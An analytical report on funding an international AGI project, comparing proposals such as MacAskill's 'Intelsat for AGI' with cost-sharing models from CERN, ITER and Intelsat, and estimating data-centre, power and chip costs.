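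Most of the pooled computing does not exist yet. The Blueprint relies on five EU gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If they used chips like the B200, they would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025 and a sixth of what Leicht wants to buy. Using 8-bit arithmetic, the five together could complete a 100-day training run of about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is between a third and a half of the training compute projected for the end of 2027 by extrapolating growth from Grok 4. The effort would be competitive, but the members would have to link sites in several countries and stop all their other work.

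The gigafactories are also late. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026. The tender now covers up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months, so the sites are unlikely to be ready before 2028.

By then the frontier will probably cost more than the Blueprint assumes. Abecassis and colleagues started with the $3 billion of hardware behind Grok 3 and multiplied it by 1.9 for each year, which gives $5.7 billion for the leading cluster in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Abilene cost an estimated $31.2 billion in 2026. Even if a third of that paid for buildings and power equipment, the hardware already cost as much as they projected for 2028. They warned that their method had significant limitations,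 and they cited much higher forecasts.

Their aim is also less demanding than Leicht's. Their partnership could focus on reliable models and new methods, and stay near the frontier without matching American spending. They argue that the partnership would be worthwhile even if it fell short, because members would gain researchers, datasets and infrastructure. Leicht thinks a project that misses the frontier isn't worth pursuing, at least as protection against losing access to American models.

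In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that a coalition fund a shared open-weights model, which anyone could download and run. The coalition would deliberately keep it one or two steps behind the leading models. They expect a good free alternative to keep prices down because customers can switch easily between AI providers. They compare the Chinese open model MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. The shared model would also be a fallback if the US cut off access again. They call it "probably affordable" but give no cost estimate.

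The saving depends on how far the model lags behind the frontier. If frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a model four months behind needs about 60 percent of the frontier's compute, and a model a year behind needs 20 to 25 percent. If all the hardware in Leicht's estimate could be reduced in the same proportion, it would cost about $175 billion with a four-month lag and $55–75 billion with a one-year lag. A follower could save more by training on a leading model's answers, but Leicht doubts that leading developers will keep their models available enough for this.

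A commenter on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, who identified as a co-author of the European "CERN for AI" plan, had moved away from supporting a publicly funded effort to compete at the frontier. The commenter was also sceptical of relying on open models, because the Chinese ones seemed to be falling further behind.

Some expensive proposals do not aim to match the frontier. Brookings estimates that a joint effort to build physical and industrial AI for places such as hospitals, ports and power grids would cost several hundred billion dollars, about as much as Leicht's project.

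| Proposal | Aim | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht | Match the best American model | About $500 billion over four years |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Reach or stay near the frontier, with an emphasis on reliability | Tens of billions for infrastructure, with no total |
| Garicano and Saa-Requejo | Keep an open model one or two steps behind | No figure |
| Brookings | Build AI for industry and critical infrastructure | Several hundred billion dollars over several years |

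The choice between these aims depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, singles out the speed of progress and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. A model that trails the frontier may be all a country needs if the gap stays small, but if it becomes large, only access to a frontier model will help, whether the country builds its own or bargains for access to another's.

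### Intelsat for AGI

Leicht does not say how his coalition would split the $500 billion, and Abecassis and colleagues leave the details to the founding members. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has suggested percentages. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. He calls the plan work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

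The US would be a member of this project, which would build AGI and then superintelligence, ideally as a monopoly. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

There would be nine founders. The US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of chips. MacAskill divides the equity, or ownership, as follows:

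- The US gets 52 percent.
- The other eight founders share 15 percent.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy 23 percent in stages.
- Countries "in good standing" receive the remaining 10 percent, half of it in equal shares and half by population. To qualify, a country must not train models above the limit without permission or attack a member.

Founding countries invest in proportion to their equity. A draft treaty in the appendix allows members to pay in money, goods or services, and puts half of the computing in the US and half in other founding countries. These terms are provisional, and members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

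MacAskill gives no total cost. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and wants the project's runs to be perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Multiplying the cost of Epoch AI's $200 billion cluster for 2030 by the same factors would give $600 billion to $2 trillion. A budget of $1 trillion is therefore a convenient example, though it may be too low on MacAskill's assumptions.

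### Who pays for the free shares

The draft does not require countries in good standing to pay for their 10 percent, so the holders of the other 90 percent have to cover the full cost. The US share of the bill is therefore 52/90, or about 58 percent.

| Holder | Equity | Bill if everyone paid ($ billion) | Bill with the 10 percent free ($ billion) | Bill before any outside sales ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
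| US | 52% | 520 | 578 | 776 |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 150 | 167 | 224 |
| Later buyers | 23% | 230 | 256 | 0 |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters because the 23 percent goes on sale in stages, to finance successive training runs. Until somebody buys it, the founders pay for everything, and the US share is 78 percent. The draft does not set a price for the later stages. Outsiders who could wait until the project looked successful and still pay the original price would avoid most of the risk. A higher price would reward the founders for taking that risk.

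Large companies could afford to buy in. The $256 billion is about four months of the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026. If American companies bought the full 23 percent, they and the US government would together pay 83 percent of the bill.

### CERN, the first Intelsat and ITER

Three existing organisations show other ways to divide the same $1 trillion.

CERN charges its members according to their average net national income over three years, for which GDP is a rough substitute. The US has a GDP of around $30 trillion and the other eight founders have about $20 trillion between them, so the US would pay $600 billion of a $1 trillion bill. Germany would pay nearly $100 billion and New Zealand about $5 billion. CERN's council can also cap any one country's share. If the founders capped the US at 25 percent, the others would owe $750 billion, almost 4 percent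 of their combined annual GDP.

Intelsat based its first shares on forecasts of how much international telephone traffic each country would send by satellite. The US received 61 percent. Countries that joined later could take up to a combined 17 percent, which reduced everyone else's share proportionally, so the US could not fall below 50.6 percent. MacAskill's 52 percent is close to that minimum.

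AI use is harder to forecast than telephone calls, because nobody knows what AGI will be able to do or who will want it. Abecassis and colleagues distinguish the cost of running a model, which rises with the number of users in each country, from the cost of training it, which does not. Members could therefore split the training bill by national income and then charge each country for the computing it uses.

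The EU, as host of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, pays about 45 percent of the construction cost, while China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US pay about 9 percent each. If the US hosted an AGI project on similar terms, it would pay $455 billion. If the other eight founders split the rest equally, each would pay $68 billion, about a quarter of New Zealand's annual GDP. Equal shares work only when the members are of roughly similar size. The host's larger share would also be hard to justify in full, since MacAskill puts half of the computing outside the US.

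| Formula | US ($ billion) | Eight other founders ($ billion) | Later investors ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, with 10 percent free | 578 | 167 | 256 |
| CERN, by national income | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| First Intelsat, by expected use | 610 | 390 | 0 |
| First Intelsat, after the maximum outside investment | 506 | 324 | 170 |
| ITER, by host share | 455 | 545 | 0 |

MacAskill's formula costs the other founders by far the least. They have about 40 percent of the nine countries' GDP but would pay only 17 percent of the bill once the outside shares were sold. Their payment would equal about 0.8 percent of their combined GDP for one year, compared with about 1.9 percent for the US.

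### Paying in kind

ITER's members deliver about 90 percent of their construction contributions as components instead of money. The members agreed on a value for each component in advance, and a country receives credit for that amount, whatever the component costs to make. This protects the other members from that country's cost overruns. But governments wanted their own industries to learn the technology, so several countries made similar parts, which made the reactor harder to assemble.

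An AGI project would face a related problem in valuing contributed goods. Suppose South Korea supplied memory chips with a market price of $20 billion that cost $10 billion to make. If the project credited the market price, South Korea would get $20 billion of equity for half that cost, while a country that paid cash would get no discount. Valuing the chips at cost would remove the advantage, but chipmakers could sell them elsewhere at full price, so the South Korean government would have to make up the difference.

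Data centres raise the same issue on a larger scale. The US could offer computing capacity that American companies already own, but the government would first have to buy it, rent it or persuade the owners to exchange it for equity. The members would then have to agree on the value of used chips.

### How much control the money buys

CERN gives each member state one vote. Under that rule, the US would pay $600 billion and have one vote out of nine, which it would be unlikely to accept. Forethought's draft allocates votes by equity. The US could therefore win any ordinary vote alone and block major decisions, such as when to release a model, because they need a two-thirds majority.

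The main proposal protects the other founders by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The draft treaty omits this condition, which could leave the US with far more power than MacAskill intended.

Companies can own equity but cannot vote. If companies bought all of the 23 percent, and the free 10 percent carried no votes, the US would hold 52 of the 67 voting points, or 78 percent, which is enough to pass major decisions alone. Other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points to prevent that.

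If two-thirds instead means two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, the founders' 67 points would barely reach the threshold, and any founder with more than a third of a point could block a decision. The treaty text does not specify which way to count.

The first Intelsat dealt with the same imbalance by requiring important decisions to have the support of members whose combined share exceeded the US share by at least 12.5 points, so neither the US nor its partners could make those decisions alone. Intelsat later based its shares on use, and by the mid-1980s the US share had fallen to roughly a quarter. MacAskill's provisional terms leave room for a similar change, but the US might be less willing to give up control over AGI than over satellites.

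Small founders could lose their say, because only countries that contribute more than 1 percent of the investment would have a seat on the board. For a $1 trillion project, that is over $10 billion, or about 4 percent of New Zealand's annual GDP. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent of the equity in proportion to GDP, New Zealand would get about 0.2 percent and no seat.

### Countries that benefit without paying

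A country may prefer to let others pay if it expects to benefit anyway. The shared open model is the clearest case, because anyone could download it, including countries that had contributed nothing. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want it to hold down prices across the whole market, which would also benefit non-members.

MacAskill deliberately accepts some free-riding. The free equity, cheap access to the project's models and a promise to respect other countries' sovereignty are meant to persuade outsiders not to build AGI themselves. The offer is generous to populous countries. If every country outside the founding group qualified, India would receive about 1 percent of the equity for free, while the average small founder would pay $21 billion for 1.9 percent.

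Membership would still have advantages. Only members could buy frontier chips or influence decisions. Countries that broke the rules would lose their equity and be shut out of AI-related trade, though that threat depends on members being willing to give up that trade themselves.

Leicht would offer other countries guaranteed access in return for helping to fund his project, at a level just below that of full members and without full voting rights. This would raise money without slowing decisions. It would also give hesitant governments a cheaper alternative to full membership, which could leave full members paying a larger share of the bill.

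### If a member leaves

A project that takes years to build is vulnerable to a change of government in any large member country. Leicht expects the US to try to lure countries away with data-centre investments and exemptions from export controls. He proposes that members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, and that any country leaving early lose what it had put in.

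Countries can leave CERN more easily than ITER. Spain withdrew from CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the laboratory carried on because no single member paid for most of it. ITER's host cannot withdraw, and the other members can do so only after ten years and still owe their share of the construction cost. However, a treaty cannot guarantee that members pay on time. For 2008, the US Congress provided only about $11 million of the $160 million requested for ITER, although the US remained a member.

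Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. In the $1 trillion example, if the eight smaller founders left after paying half of their share, the project would be about $83 billion short, which the US could probably cover. If the US left after paying half of its share, the gap would be $289 billion, more than the other founders originally owed in total.

The US would also have half the data centres on its territory. MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, and splitting the encrypted model among the founders so that at least two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. These measures might stop the US from taking the model if it left, but they would not replace its funding.

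## What a gigawatt of data centre costs

Data centres are the largest cost in nearly all of these estimates, and analysts usually price them by the gigawatt. One gigawatt of IT capacity, the power the computing equipment can draw, costs roughly $40–50 billion with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and about $60 billion with its newer Rubin chips. Electricity adds around $600 million a year.

### Where the money goes

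In late 2025, the brokerage Bernstein published a cost breakdown, summarised in Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), that puts a Blackwell site at $35 billion per gigawatt. That gigawatt appears to cover power for the whole site, including cooling. In a later estimate, Bernstein assumed that server racks use 78 percent of a site's power. The last column of the table applies that share to the 2025 figures.

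| Item | Share of cost | Per gigawatt of site power ($ billion) | Per gigawatt of IT capacity ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | 13.7 | 17.5 |
| Other processors | 3% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Networking | 13% | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Electrical and mechanical equipment, including cooling | About 33% | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Buildings, land and other costs (the remainder) | About 11% | 3.8 | 4.9 |
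| Total | 100% | 35 | 45 |

Generators and turbines make up about 6 percent of the total cost, transformers 5 percent, backup power supplies 4 percent and cooling 4 percent.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives almost the same total, $44 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, but assigns more of it to computing hardware ($30 billion, with $14 billion for everything else). Other estimates of the hardware share range from 66 percent (McKinsey) to 80 percent (Bank of America). *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) suggests that McKinsey's figure is lower because it seems to include data centres that aren't built for AI.

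In 2026 Epoch AI also estimated that a typical American site with 1 gigawatt of IT capacity costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including a return on the money invested. The site's equipment draws 71 percent of its maximum power on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, so the site uses about 810 megawatts. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total.

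### Why published totals differ

Some analysts divide a site's cost by the power of its computing equipment and others by the power of the whole site, which Epoch AI estimates is about 1.3 times as much. The table converts the main estimates to the same basis.

| Estimate | Chips | Published cost | Per gigawatt of IT capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, typical site, 2025 | Various | $44 billion per GW of IT | $44 billion |
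| Epoch AI, Abilene, 2026 | Blackwell | $31.2 billion for 824 MW of IT | $38 billion |
| Epoch AI, New Carlisle, 2026 | Amazon Trainium2 | $39.3 billion for 1,037 MW of IT | $38 billion |
| Bernstein, 2025 | Blackwell | $35 billion per GW of site power | $45 billion |
| Bernstein, 2026 | Blackwell | $40.5 billion per GW of site power | $52 billion |
| Bernstein, 2026 | Rubin | $47.3 billion per GW of site power | $61 billion |
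| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | Not stated | $50 billion per GW | $50–64 billion |

The Chinese news report *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), gives 2026 figures from the brokerage Bernstein. A Rubin rack costs about $9.1 million, and a gigawatt of site power can support 3,557 of them. The racks cost $32.3 billion, and buildings, cooling and electrical equipment add $15 billion. The total is about $4 billion higher than Bernstein's calculation at historical memory and storage prices.

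Per gigawatt, a Rubin site costs more than a Blackwell site but performs roughly twice as much 8-bit arithmetic. Each Rubin rack performs 3.5 times as much as a Blackwell rack, but it also uses more power, so a gigawatt supports fewer racks. The cost per gigawatt therefore doesn't show how much computing the money buys. Abilene and New Carlisle both cost $38 billion per gigawatt, but Abilene has over 50 percent more computing power per gigawatt.

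The estimates are less independent than they look. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, gave the same cost per gigawatt as Bernstein and the same number of racks, 3,557. He was probably repeating Bernstein's estimate. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reports Huang's estimate of $50 billion, which includes land, power and the building, but his company sells most of the equipment.

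Leicht's estimated total for the chips and data centres of a multinational project works out at a little over $50 billion per gigawatt. The total is reasonable for Blackwell chips at 2026 prices, but too low for Rubin chips unless the project buys fewer gigawatts.

### The price of new power plants

Two of the AGI estimates, Aschenbrenner's and Berg and Ho's, assume that gas-fired power plants cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt. A plant ordered now would probably cost at least twice as much.

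GridLab's *The New Reality of Power Generation* (2025) collects prices from utilities' plans and regulatory filings, many of which are confidential. According to Latitude Media's *Gas turbine prices are up and aren't going down anytime soon*, combined-cycle plants due to open within a few years cost between $1,116 and $1,427 per kilowatt, while those due in 2030 or 2031 routinely cost $2,000 or more. Combined-cycle plants use the waste heat from a gas turbine to generate more electricity.

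A 2026 forecast by the research firm Wood Mackenzie supports this. The firm expects turbines alone to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times their 2019 price, according to E&E News' *Gas turbine costs to spike 195% from data center boom, report says*. Turbines make up 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which implies a total of $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt.

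Even so, the higher price barely changes the AGI estimates. Berg and Ho's larger cluster would probably need 18.5 gigawatts, which would cost $37 billion at $2,000 per kilowatt, or 5 percent of their three-year budget. Aschenbrenner's power plants would cost $200 billion, a fifth of the cost of his trillion-dollar cluster instead of a tenth.

The turbines are harder to get than to pay for. S&P Global reports orders for 51 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2025 and another 18 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026. In the years before that, annual orders never exceeded 11 gigawatts. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, says it is sold out through 2028. Two utilities in Kentucky paid it $25 million to reserve a turbine for a plant due to open in 2030. Siemens Energy has a waiting time of about three years, according to the energy-training company EUCI. Siemens Energy expects to deliver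 15 to 16 gigawatts of turbines in 2026, less than Berg and Ho's cluster alone would need.

### Waiting for a grid connection

A project can avoid buying turbines by connecting to the grid. The connection is usually a small part of the cost, although its price varies by site. Transformers make up about 5 percent of Bernstein's total, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat substations and connection work as minor items.

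According to figures mainly from the International Energy Agency, the wait to connect a new data centre to the grid is one to three years in most of the United States and up to seven in northern Virginia. It is five to seven years in Britain, up to seven in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. A European or multinational project could therefore have its money and chips years before it had enough electricity.

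Many American developers run on gas turbines or engines installed on site until the grid connection is ready. Among the US sites that Epoch AI tracks, those with their own power took an average of 13 months to start operating, compared with 25 months for those that relied on the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use 18 and 30 months in their calculations, because Epoch's sample may over-represent unusually fast projects and queues have grown since.

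On-site power works well for a few hundred megawatts. At several gigawatts, it is harder to make reliable, and few contractors have experience building it. Epoch AI found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of total power. A 5-gigawatt project would probably have to use several sites or take longer.

A government could shorten the wait by using its legal powers to put its own orders for transformers and turbines ahead of other buyers', though Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that this kind of central control could go wrong. It could also agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. The International Energy Agency estimates that the US and EU grids could take about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those sites cut their demand 1 percent of the time. A state laboratory with few customers could do this by pausing a training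 run, whereas cloud companies can't easily switch off their customers' services for hours.

### What a year's delay costs

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* compares the cost of delay with the cost of electricity, using a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. The data centre runs for 12 years on Blackwell chips that are replaced every four years. The model includes revenue, taxes, and the costs of construction, equipment, electricity and staff. It also includes a value for the business at the end, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Future income is discounted by about 6 percent a year, after inflation.

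Each country's result is the average of two cases. In one, the owner generates power on site until the grid connection is ready, and in the other, the data centre stays idle until then. The American site takes an average of 24 months to start operating and another 12 to reach full capacity. It is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value the site would lose under each change.

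| Change at the US site | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| Price of on-site turbines doubles | 168 |

A one-year delay therefore costs nearly a quarter more than doubling the price of electricity for the life of the site. At the model's price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs less than 5 percent of the site's revenue, while each month of delay postpones nearly $200 million of sales.

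The exact ranking depends on how much the chips can earn. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume $10 an hour for each chip, which is close to the lowest advertised price for renting one without a long contract. Large customers usually pay less. At lower rental prices, a delay would cost less but the electricity bill would stay the same, and the gap between the two is small enough that their order could reverse. The model also counts money in whole years, which distorts some results for shorter delays.

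Huang, arguing for speed, says a three-month delay at a 1-gigawatt site postpones about $10 billion of revenue. Scaled to 1 gigawatt, the Carnegie result is a loss of about $1.8 billion. Huang counts all the postponed sales, whereas the Carnegie model counts only the value the owner loses by receiving the money later. He also expects a gigawatt to earn $40 billion a year, compared with about $24 billion in the model's early years.

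A government that doesn't sell computing would lose none of this revenue. Delay would mainly reduce its lead over rivals, leave it paying researchers who don't have enough computing power, and let chips go out of date in storage. Companies usually limit the storage problem by taking delivery of chips near the end of construction. A government would find that harder under the multiyear supply contracts that the USCC recommended if the delivery dates were fixed.

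### A reference project

The reference project is fixed at 5 gigawatts of IT capacity, 3,000 staff and a five-year budget, which makes it easier to compare the other assumptions behind the AGI estimates. The last column shows what the same project would cost using Epoch AI's 2025 costs per gigawatt and the electricity use and price from its 2026 model.

| Item | Assumption | Five-year cost ($ billion) | With Epoch's figures ($ billion) |
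|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware and networking | $28 billion per gigawatt | 140 | 150 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | $12 billion per gigawatt | 60 | 70 |
| Electricity | 5 gigawatts at $70 per megawatt-hour | 15 | 15 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at $1 million a year | 15 | 15 |
| Total | | 230 | 250 |

The round figures are close enough to the published estimates to keep. The capital cost of $40 billion per gigawatt lies between Epoch's typical $44 billion and the $38 billion it estimates for both Abilene and New Carlisle. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the total would be $220 billion. The $60 billion for buildings and power equipment is probably a little low, especially compared with Bernstein's breakdown, but using Epoch's $70 billion would raise the total by only 4 percent.

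The electricity figure is sound, although it assumes a low price and high usage. Running 5 gigawatts constantly at $70 per megawatt-hour costs $3.1 billion a year. Under Epoch's assumptions, the site would draw about 4 gigawatts on average at $83 per megawatt-hour, which costs just under $3 billion.

At Abilene's efficiency, the project would have about 6 million H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of around $32,000 each. These figures are for Blackwell chips. Five gigawatts of Rubin chips would cost about $300 billion to build at Bernstein's prices, but would provide about twice as much computing power. A project that needed only the equivalent of 6 million H100s could build about half as many gigawatts with Rubin chips, for less than $200 billion.

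The total leaves out interest, taxes and maintenance. It also assumes the whole site and all the staff are in place from the first day, which overstates spending on electricity and salaries in the early years. The project buys its power from the grid, so the budget has no separate line for power plants. Building 6.5 gigawatts of gas plants, enough for the computers and the cooling, would cost about $13 billion at $2,000 per kilowatt. The project would then pay for fuel and upkeep instead of the full grid price of $70 per megawatt-hour.

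If the price of electricity doubled from the reference price of $70 per megawatt-hour to $140, the project would pay $6 billion a year for electricity instead of $3 billion. Its five-year total would rise 6.5 percent, from $230 billion to $245 billion. If the reference price tripled, the total would be $260 billion. British industrial prices are about three times American ones.

If the chips last five years, the $140 billion of hardware costs $28 billion a year whether or not it has power. Leaving it idle for a year would waste about nine times what the project spends annually on electricity.

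## Chip prices, supplier margins and what a government would pay

The reference project spends $140 billion on computing hardware. If three-quarters of that, $105 billion, went to Nvidia, the equipment would cost Nvidia only about $26 billion to make, because its gross margin (the share of its price above direct production cost) is about 75 percent. A government that could buy at close to production cost would cut the price of the whole project by about a third. US purchasing law makes it difficult for the government to get such a price, and other governments have even less power to demand one.

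### What the latest accelerators cost

Nvidia publishes no list price for its data-centre chips. Jensen Huang said while chief executive that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Tom's Hardware reported that he later said prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip. Most other figures are analysts' estimates.

Morgan Stanley estimates that the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack, the latest Blackwell version, cost around $2.5 million, or $35,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports that the bank expects big cloud companies to pay $55,000 for each of the newer Rubin GPUs. AMD's prices are harder to find, but HSBC analysts estimated in mid-2025 that the company's MI355X sold for about $25,000.

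Google used to keep its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers, but now also sells them. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* describes a direct sale to Anthropic of about 400,000 Ironwood chips, the seventh TPU generation, for about $10 billion, or about $25,000 each.

The table compares prices at each product's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Product | Estimated price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
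|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 2025 | $26,000 | 1 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $30,000–40,000 | 2.5 | $12,000–16,000 |
| Nvidia GB300, per GPU | $35,000 | 2.5 | $14,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin, per GPU | $55,000 | 8.75 | $6,300 |
| AMD MI355X | $25,000 | 2.5 | $10,000 |
| Google Ironwood | $25,000 | 2.3 | $11,000 |
| GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | $4 million | 180 | $22,000 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 72 GPUs (Morgan Stanley) | $7.8 million | 630 | $12,000 |
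| Vera Rubin rack, 72 GPUs (Bernstein) | $9.1 million | 630 | $14,000 |

The rack prices are the better guide for a budget because they include networking, ordinary processors and cooling. The $55,000 price for a Rubin GPU also seems to exclude its memory, which Bernstein lists separately at $1.09 million per rack, or about $15,000 per GPU. If Anthropic's $10 billion paid for finished racks, Ironwood cost half as much per H100-equivalent as a GB300 rack.

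Comparing chips by top speed favours some over others, so tests on real work are useful. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis published inference tests in which Ironwood did up to 50 percent more work per dollar than the B200 and B300. In *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, Peddie puts Ironwood's total cost of ownership 44 percent below that of a comparable GB200 server.

### What they cost to make

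A B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to produce, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The high-bandwidth memory costs $2,900, packaging $1,100 and the processor silicon $900. Packages that fail their tests add another $1,000 because the memory and silicon inside them cannot be recovered. Power components, the circuit board and assembly account for the rest. At a price of $30,000 to $40,000, the gross margin on the chip alone is about 80 percent.

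Nvidia reported a lower gross margin on its sales as a whole, 74.8 percent on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Epoch AI suggests that the servers and racks in which Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips probably carry lower margins than the chips do. The company-wide figure is therefore the right one for a project that buys complete systems.

Estimates for Rubin are consistent with these figures, although rougher. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives a production cost of $38,902 for a unit of two Rubin GPUs and one ordinary processor, 62 percent of it for memory. Morgan Stanley's prices for those three chips total $115,000, which implies a margin of 66 percent. If customers pay for the memory in addition to that price, as in Bernstein's breakdown, the margin is about 77 percent.

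### How fast computing gets cheaper

Berg and Ho assumed that a dollar would buy 30 percent more computing each year, and Aschenbrenner assumed 35 percent. Both rates look low compared with actual sales. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, and found that performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent.

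Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A project that bought most of its chips late in a chip generation would have gained much less than the average growth rate suggests.

There are several reasons to use a lower rate in a cost estimate. Epoch's rate is adjusted for inflation, and without that adjustment it is 45 percent. Its measure also counts the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, although the chip is no faster than the GB200 at the 8-bit arithmetic that most of the AGI estimates assume. Counting the GB300 at the GB200's speed lowers the inflation-adjusted rate to about 40 percent. Epoch also prices TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

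Chips are also only part of the cost. According to 卜, Bernstein estimates that a billion dollars spent on a complete Rubin data centre buys 1.8 times as much computing as the same sum spent on a Blackwell one. If the two generations are two years apart, computing per dollar grows 34 percent a year, almost exactly what Aschenbrenner assumed. OpenAI's Abilene site implied 28 percent. A range of 30 to 35 percent therefore seems reasonable for a whole project, with 49 percent as an optimistic case for chips alone.

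Hardware that costs $140 billion today would cost $64 billion in three years if performance per dollar improved by 30 percent a year, $57 billion at 35 percent and $42 billion at 49 percent.

### When memory and packaging run short

Shortages can offset part of this improvement. Bernstein expects the price of HBM4, the memory on Rubin chips, to rise from about $16.60 per gigabyte to $53 by 2027. A Vera Rubin rack holds 20.7 terabytes of HBM4, so the increase would add about $750,000 per rack. The price of flash storage has risen even faster, roughly elevenfold in the three years to May 2026.

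Bernstein allows $3.2 million per rack for memory and storage, compared with $2 million at historical prices. A site drawing 5 gigawatts, including cooling, would hold about 17,800 Rubin racks, so the difference would come to about $21 billion.

A buyer with enough money may still be unable to get the memory. Nvidia expected to receive only about 60 percent of the low-power memory it wanted for its CPUs, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026). It reportedly planned to halve the amount in each rack, which would save around $600,000. A buyer comparing quotes would need to check that the cheaper rack still had enough memory for its work.

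Packaging is another bottleneck because TSMC packages chips for Nvidia and many of its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia uses 63 to 70 percent of TSMC's capacity for the packaging method that Blackwell chips require. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* notes that MediaTek, which helps Google develop TPUs, reportedly asked TSMC for seven times as much of this capacity. A government that switched from Nvidia to Google would therefore still have to wait for TSMC to package its chips.

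Buyers with signed orders have some protection, because Nvidia has absorbed higher costs to keep to agreed prices. It expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the current quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia plans new prices for the financial year starting in early 2027 and expects them to bring the margin back to 72 or 73 percent. Nvidia has not said how much prices will rise. If costs rise no further, raising the margin from 71.5 to 72.5 percent would require a price increase of nearly 4 percent, or about $4 billion on the $105 billion order.

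### What governments have paid

Governments already buy AI supercomputers, though on a much smaller scale. Each chip in the three machines below performs about as well as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Machine | Announced cost | Accelerators | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | $600 million | About 44,500 AMD MI300A | $13,500 |
| JUPITER, Germany | €273 million | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | $12,000 |
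| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | £225 million | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | $51,000 |

Isambard-AI appears to have cost four times as much per chip as JUPITER, which uses the same accelerator, but the two totals cover different things. JUPITER's is a supplier contract for delivering, installing and maintaining the machine, while Isambard-AI's is the British government's investment in the whole facility.

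JUPITER's buyers seem to have negotiated an excellent price. Their contract dates from 2023, when an H100 alone cost $30,000, according to Epoch AI. Suppliers may accept low margins on a flagship scientific machine because it brings publicity and helps them test new technology. El Capitan's price may also be low because its buyers signed their contract in 2019, before the boom in demand for AI chips.

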